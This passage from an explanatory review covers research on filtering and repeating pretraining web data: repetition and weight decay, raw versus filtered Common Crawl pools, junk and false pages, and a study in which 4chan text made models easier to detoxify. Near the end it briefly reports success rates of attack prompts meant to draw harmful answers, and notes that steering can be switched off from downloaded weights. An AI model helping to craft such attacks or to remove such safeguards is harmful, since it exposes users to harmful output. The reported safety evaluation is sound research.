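| 1 | 55.0 | 54.7 | 54.6 |
| 2 | 54.1 | 54.6 | 54.5 |
| 5 | 53.2 | 53.9 | 52.8 |
| 10 | 48.9 | 52.3 | 51.3 |

Doubling the weight decay recovered more than half of the performance lost by making ten passes over the data. Fang and colleagues suggest multiplying the weight decay by roughly the square root of the number of passes. For ten passes, that would more than triple it, which looks slightly too high based on this table.

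Repetition did more harm when the model was large relative to the amount of training text. The filtered data performed better because it started with a larger advantage; it was no more resistant to repetition than the unfiltered data.

A developer can also repeat some pages more than others. Fang and colleagues needed 138 billion tokens, more than the distinct pages in their collection could supply. When they repeated every page about equally, the trained model had a Core score of 40.4. The score was 41.2 when they used up to five copies of the pages a classifier rated highest and fewer copies of lower-rated pages.

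Another experiment suggests that the number of copies a page has on the web is a sign of its quality. A model trained on one copy of each DCLM-Baseline page with at least seven near-copies had a higher Core score than one trained on a random sample (45.8 against 44.4), but a lower MMLU score (40.0 against 42.2). People may copy pages they find useful. However, these pages had already passed DCLM's filters, so the result may not hold for raw Common Crawl, where the most copied text includes many cookie notices.

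In Goyal's fits, fresh but worse data became more useful than repeating better data after about four passes, while in Fang's experiments the better data was still more useful after ten. The two studies used different kinds of model, and Fang's group adjusted their training for repeated data. Fang's group also thought their result would probably reverse if text were much scarcer than compute, with a few passes through RefinedWeb beating a great many through DCLM-Baseline.

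### The best loss a dataset can give

*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* considers an extreme case of data scarcity. Christopher Mohri, John Duchi and Tatsunori Hashimoto of Stanford borrowed the title from a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton. Sutton's "bitter lesson" is that simpler methods that make better use of more computation tend eventually to outperform methods that build in human knowledge.

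They define the value of a dataset D as

L*(D) = the lowest loss of any model trained on D, over all model sizes and training lengths.

Xie's definition of quality includes a budget for data and compute. This definition lets the compute budget grow without limit, so a messy page lowers a dataset's quality only if it makes the best possible model worse, not if it merely wastes compute during training. The definition therefore suits someone who has run out of text but is a poor guide for anyone whose compute will run out first.

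Training repeatedly on all 240 trillion tokens of the DCLM pool would take too much compute, so Mohri and colleagues applied five filters to a random sample of 670 million tokens. Each filter is either part of DCLM's pipeline or the whole pipeline. Because they sampled the pool before filtering it, each filter keeps about the same fraction of the sample as it would of the full pool.

| Filter | Share of tokens kept | Tokens left |
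|---|---|---|
| Gopher's common-word rule | 50.4% | 338 million |
| Gopher's repetition rules | 45.3% | 304 million |
| English only | 28.2% | 189 million |
| RefinedWeb's rules, including the three above | 13% | 87 million |
| DCLM-Baseline | 2.1% | 14 million |

They trained models of different sizes on each dataset for different lengths of time, tuning the weight decay as Fang's group had recommended. Across the whole study, the models had between 15 million and 7 billion parameters. The main measure was average loss on C4, FineWeb-Edu, and the machine-written Cosmopedia. None of these resembles raw Common Crawl, so the choice of test didn't obviously favour the unfiltered pool.

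### From the worst dataset to the best

With 15 million parameters, filtering was clearly better. The unfiltered pool showed no sign of catching up with the four looser filters, even after 100 billion tokens. With 330 million parameters or more, the unfiltered pool eventually gave better results than all five filters, and larger models reached that point sooner. The lowest loss, 3.37, came from a 1-billion-parameter model trained on the unfiltered pool.

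A developer with little compute should therefore still filter. At every budget, at least two other datasets beat the one the repetition rules produced.

Mohri and colleagues repeated the comparison with 100 million tokens of DCLM-Baseline, more than RefinedWeb's rules had left. The pool and the looser filters still won with enough training and a large enough model. This is evidence against the objection that DCLM-Baseline lost only because 14 million tokens are too few to train any useful model.

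Here the result conflicts with Fang's, and the amount of text per parameter probably explains most of the difference. Even at ten passes, Fang's 12.6-billion-parameter model had about two distinct tokens per parameter. Mohri's 1-billion-parameter model had one token of DCLM-Baseline for every 70 parameters, or one for every ten in the enlarged version. Repeating good pages ten times can work when there are plenty of them but fail when a model has nearly memorised them. Fang's group also compared DCLM-Baseline only with RefinedWeb, which is already filtered, and judged models by benchmarks instead of loss.

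The choice of measure could matter, since Ankner showed experimentally that the model with the better loss can do worse at answering questions. Mohri and colleagues also tested their models on three sets of easy questions, including ARC-Easy. The trends were roughly the same as for loss but far noisier, so the evidence about loss is much stronger than the evidence about answering questions.

It is not very surprising that more text helps when compute is unlimited, but it is surprising that the rejected pages were useful at all. C4's developers, for example, removed such text because they expected it to be useless or harmful. In these experiments, it harmed only small models and models that had not trained for long.

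### Random strings and shuffled words

Mohri and colleagues tested how bad text must be before it hurts a large model by adding two kinds of junk text to the pool. For the first, they invented 10,000 "words" of three to eight random letters and strung them together at random. For the second, they took web pages from outside the pool and shuffled the words on each.

Both kinds of junk made the smallest model worse but did less harm as the models grew, until random strings had almost no effect. Adding random text equal to a fifth of the pool even seemed to help slightly, perhaps because it reduced memorisation.

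The shuffled pages hurt small models more but eventually helped larger ones. For a model with 330 million parameters trained on about 11 billion tokens, every mixture with shuffled pages beat the pool alone except the one with eight times as much shuffled text as normal text, and its loss was still falling when training stopped. In a shuffled version of the beekeeper's page, "mites" and "hives" would still appear together, so a model could learn that they are connected.

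The experiment shows that a large model can learn something from damaged pages without much harm to what it learns from intact ones. This doesn't make shuffled text good data. The shuffled pages were new to the model, and they would surely have taught it more in their normal order.

Training on shuffled text had one lasting drawback, which appeared at the start of a document. The model has no earlier words there to indicate whether the text is in order, so its prediction has to allow for both possibilities. When Mohri and colleagues measured loss on only the first token, the mixture with twice as much shuffled text as normal text lost its advantage over the pool. Few uses of a language model depend on predicting the first token.

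They suggest that a large model can handle junk with components that don't interfere with the rest. They show this mathematically for a much simpler model, which multiplies its input by a matrix of limited rank. The rank r is roughly the number of separate patterns the model can store. If the kinds of data have inputs that never overlap, the lowest possible error is

unavoidable noise + σ²ᵣ₊₁ + σ²ᵣ₊₂ + …,

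where the σ² terms are the strengths of the patterns, from strongest to weakest, and the sum covers those that don't fit. Suppose that two useful patterns have strengths of 9 and 4, and a junk pattern has a strength of 6. A model with room for two will store the 9 and the 6, and lose a useful pattern to the junk. A model with room for three stores everything, and the junk does no harm.

The proof covers what such a model could learn from unlimited data. It is consistent with the difference between small and large models, but it doesn't explain why shuffled pages eventually helped, or what happens when a model is trained on the same pages many times.

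### From 10 billion tokens to 240 trillion

The results changed with the size of the sample, and 670 million tokens is tiny compared with the full pool. A model with 1 billion parameters needed about one pass through the 670-million-token sample before unfiltered text beat RefinedWeb's selection, about three passes through a 2-billion-token sample, and ten through a 10-billion-token sample. A model with 80 million parameters trained on the largest sample never reached that point. For a model of fixed size, then, filtering becomes more attractive as the sample grows, and unfiltered text keeps its advantage only if the model grows too.

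Mohri and colleagues used these crossing points to estimate how much compute it would take to reach the crossing point with the full pool. They had to assume how developers would spend that compute, so they tried two rules, training on 600 tokens per parameter and making four passes through the pool. Under each rule, they found the compute at the crossing point for several model sizes, plotted it against pool size, and extended the line to 240 trillion tokens. Both lines fitted the measurements closely (R² above 0.99) and reached about 10³⁰ FLOPs.

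The formula from DataComp-LM, 6 × parameters × tokens, shows what such a training run would involve:

| Rule | Parameters | Passes through 240 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 600 tokens per parameter | about 17 trillion | about 42 |
| Four passes | about 170 trillion | 4 |

The two rules agree on the total compute but imply models that differ in size by a factor of ten.

The estimated crossing point would take about 2,000 times as much compute as the largest current training run, which *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* puts at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOPs. The paper also cites a forecast of 10²⁹ FLOPs by 2030, which would still be a tenth of the amount needed.

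Many leading models use less compute than the estimate. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, discussed the company's training in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* in December 2026. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that set new performance records, used under 10²⁶ FLOPs, which is less than a ten-thousandth of the estimate. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), this figure includes both pretraining and later stages of training. A commenter there, Vladimir Nesov, points out that Anthropic's largest models may have used more, since the claim is only about "most" models.

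The estimate is uncertain. On the largest pool, the 1-billion-parameter model reached its crossing point after about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, and the estimate extends the line to more than a billion times that much compute. Even if the line fits the few measured points very well, the trend may not hold that far beyond them. Mohri and colleagues also saw loss start to rise again in some very long runs, at around a hundred passes or more over the data, and warn that the unfiltered pool may then never overtake the filtered one.

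Duplicates are another difficulty. A page is more likely to have copies in a large random sample of the web than in a small one. Fang and colleagues found that near-copies made up 33% of a version of DCLM-Baseline built from a small part of Common Crawl, and 83% of one built from twenty times as many files. The full pool probably has much less distinct text per token than the samples. Mohri and colleagues don't expect this to change their general conclusion, but it could move the crossing point.

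The estimate also compares the raw pool only with RefinedWeb's rules, and a better filter might outperform the raw pool up to a larger scale. BETR's finding that larger models need less filtering suggests that developers can loosen a filter gradually instead of dropping it. At the budgets developers have now, the experiments support testing looser filters but give little reason to stop filtering.

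### Pages that are false

False pages are still likely to harm a large model. The model can learn to recognise a page of random strings and treat it differently from other pages, but a page that gives Copenhagen as the capital of France looks like any other page about France. Mohri and colleagues expect a model that sees enough of these pages to learn the wrong capital.

They describe the difference with a simple model of what a language model does with a question. It finds the training passages most like the question and gives each answer a probability equal to its share of them, counting closer matches more heavily. Let p be the correct answer's share before filtering. Then

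gain from filtering = −ln(p + (1 − p) × (share of wrong passages kept / share of right passages kept)).

Filtering helps only if it keeps a smaller share of the wrong passages than of the right ones. Suppose Common Crawl has ten equally relevant passages on how long to leave a mite treatment in a hive, and nine are right. A filter that drops only the wrong one raises the correct answer's share from 90% to 100%. A filter that keeps the wrong one and three of the right ones lowers it to 75%. A filter that favors good prose could easily do this if the wrong passage is well written and most of the right ones are in messy forum posts. The replica of GPT-3's filter, for example, didn't distinguish the news outlets that fact-checkers trust from other outlets.

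To get a rough idea of how much false text there is, Mohri and colleagues searched Common Crawl for pages containing keywords from MMLU questions. They asked GPT5-mini, an OpenAI model, whether each page supported the correct answer, refuted it, or did neither. These are the average numbers of pages in each subject:

| Subject | Supports | Refutes | Related, but neither | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
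| World religions | 5.89 | 0.00 | 13.22 | 7.50 |
| Astronomy | 2.03 | 0.14 | 10.14 | 17.41 |
| College biology | 2.67 | 0.17 | 11.07 | 13.40 |
| Medical genetics | 2.80 | 0.23 | 14.30 | 11.23 |

In every subject, supporting pages outnumbered refuting ones by at least twelve to one. This is reassuring about academic facts, but the check was small and relied on another language model's judgment. The researchers also chose subjects with rare keywords, such as medical genetics, and people who write about such subjects probably have some knowledge of them. The results might be quite different for miracle cures, election rumours or folk remedies for mites. The pool also predates most AI-written pages, and Mohri and colleagues say it is unclear whether those will do harm.

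### Toxic data that made models less toxic

These experiments all measured models right after pretraining, but developers train a model further before releasing it. Loss at the end of pretraining doesn't fully predict the released model's abilities. According to Radar Digital, Kaplan's figures show that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of abilities. Data that looks bad after pretraining might also prove useful after further training.

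*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025), by Li, Chen and colleagues at Harvard, tested this with toxic text. Longpre's experiments had already shown that filtering out toxic pages makes a model worse at recognising toxicity. Li and colleagues suspected that this filtering also makes toxic behaviour harder to remove.

Their reasoning starts with how a model stores concepts. Many concepts seem to correspond to directions in the space of numbers that a model computes as it reads. There are more concepts than dimensions, so some directions have to overlap. Li and colleagues measure a concept's entanglement by its greatest overlap with any other:

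entanglement of concept i = the largest |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other concepts j,

where each v is a vector of length 1 in the concept's direction. A value of 0 means that the concept overlaps with nothing else. In a toy model with only four dimensions, a rare concept was badly entangled, and it became less so as the researchers added examples of it. If toxicity is rare in the training data, then, pushing a model away from it may disturb unrelated abilities.

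The researchers trained models with about 1 billion parameters on a fixed amount of text from C4, plus enough posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, to make up between 0% and 25% of the data. They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic. These included steering, which shifts some of the model's internal numbers away from the toxic direction as it writes, and DPO, which trains the model further on pairs of better and worse answers.

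The table compares training data containing no 4chan text with training data containing 10%, the share that worked best with steering. Toxicity scores run from 0 to 100 on prompts from two test sets, and loss on ordinary web text measures how much each method damaged the model.

| Method | Toxicity on ToxiGen, 0% and 10% | Toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts, 0% and 10% | Loss, 0% and 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
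| None | 41.4 and 49.5 | 31.2 and 46.1 | 2.60 and 2.62 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 and 29.1 | 31.0 and 24.8 | 2.62 and 2.62 |
| DPO | 38.9 and 27.5 | 29.7 and 13.0 | 2.71 and 2.73 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 and 16.3 | 24.8 and 20.1 | 2.63 and 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 and 8.2 | 20.4 and 14.3 | 2.72 and 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 and 2.6 | 13.3 and 7.1 | 2.88 and 3.23 |

Before any treatment, the model trained on 4chan was more toxic than the model trained only on C4, but it was less toxic after every treatment in the table. When 4chan text made up more than 10% of the training data, the steered models became more toxic again, though still less so than the model trained only on C4.

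The same strength of steering did more damage to the 4chan model, so comparing the two models row by row overstates its advantage. It is fairer to compare medium steering of the 4chan model with strong steering of the other, since these did similar damage (losses of 2.85 and 2.88). At those settings, the 4chan model was much less toxic on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) and about the same on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 against 13.3). It still has an advantage, but a smaller one than in the last row of the table.

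Li and colleagues also attacked the models with prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. Without steering, about 80% of the attacks succeeded on each model. With strong steering, 46% succeeded on the model trained only on C4 and 38.5% on the one trained partly on 4chan.

The best share of toxic text may be quite different for larger models, and the result may not apply to other unwanted text, such as falsehoods. The benefit also depends on steering staying on. Anyone who can download the model's weights can switch it off, which leaves them with a more toxic model than one trained without 4chan. Developers have good reason to leave 4chan out if they release a model without further training, but may do better to include some of it if they control how people use the finished model.
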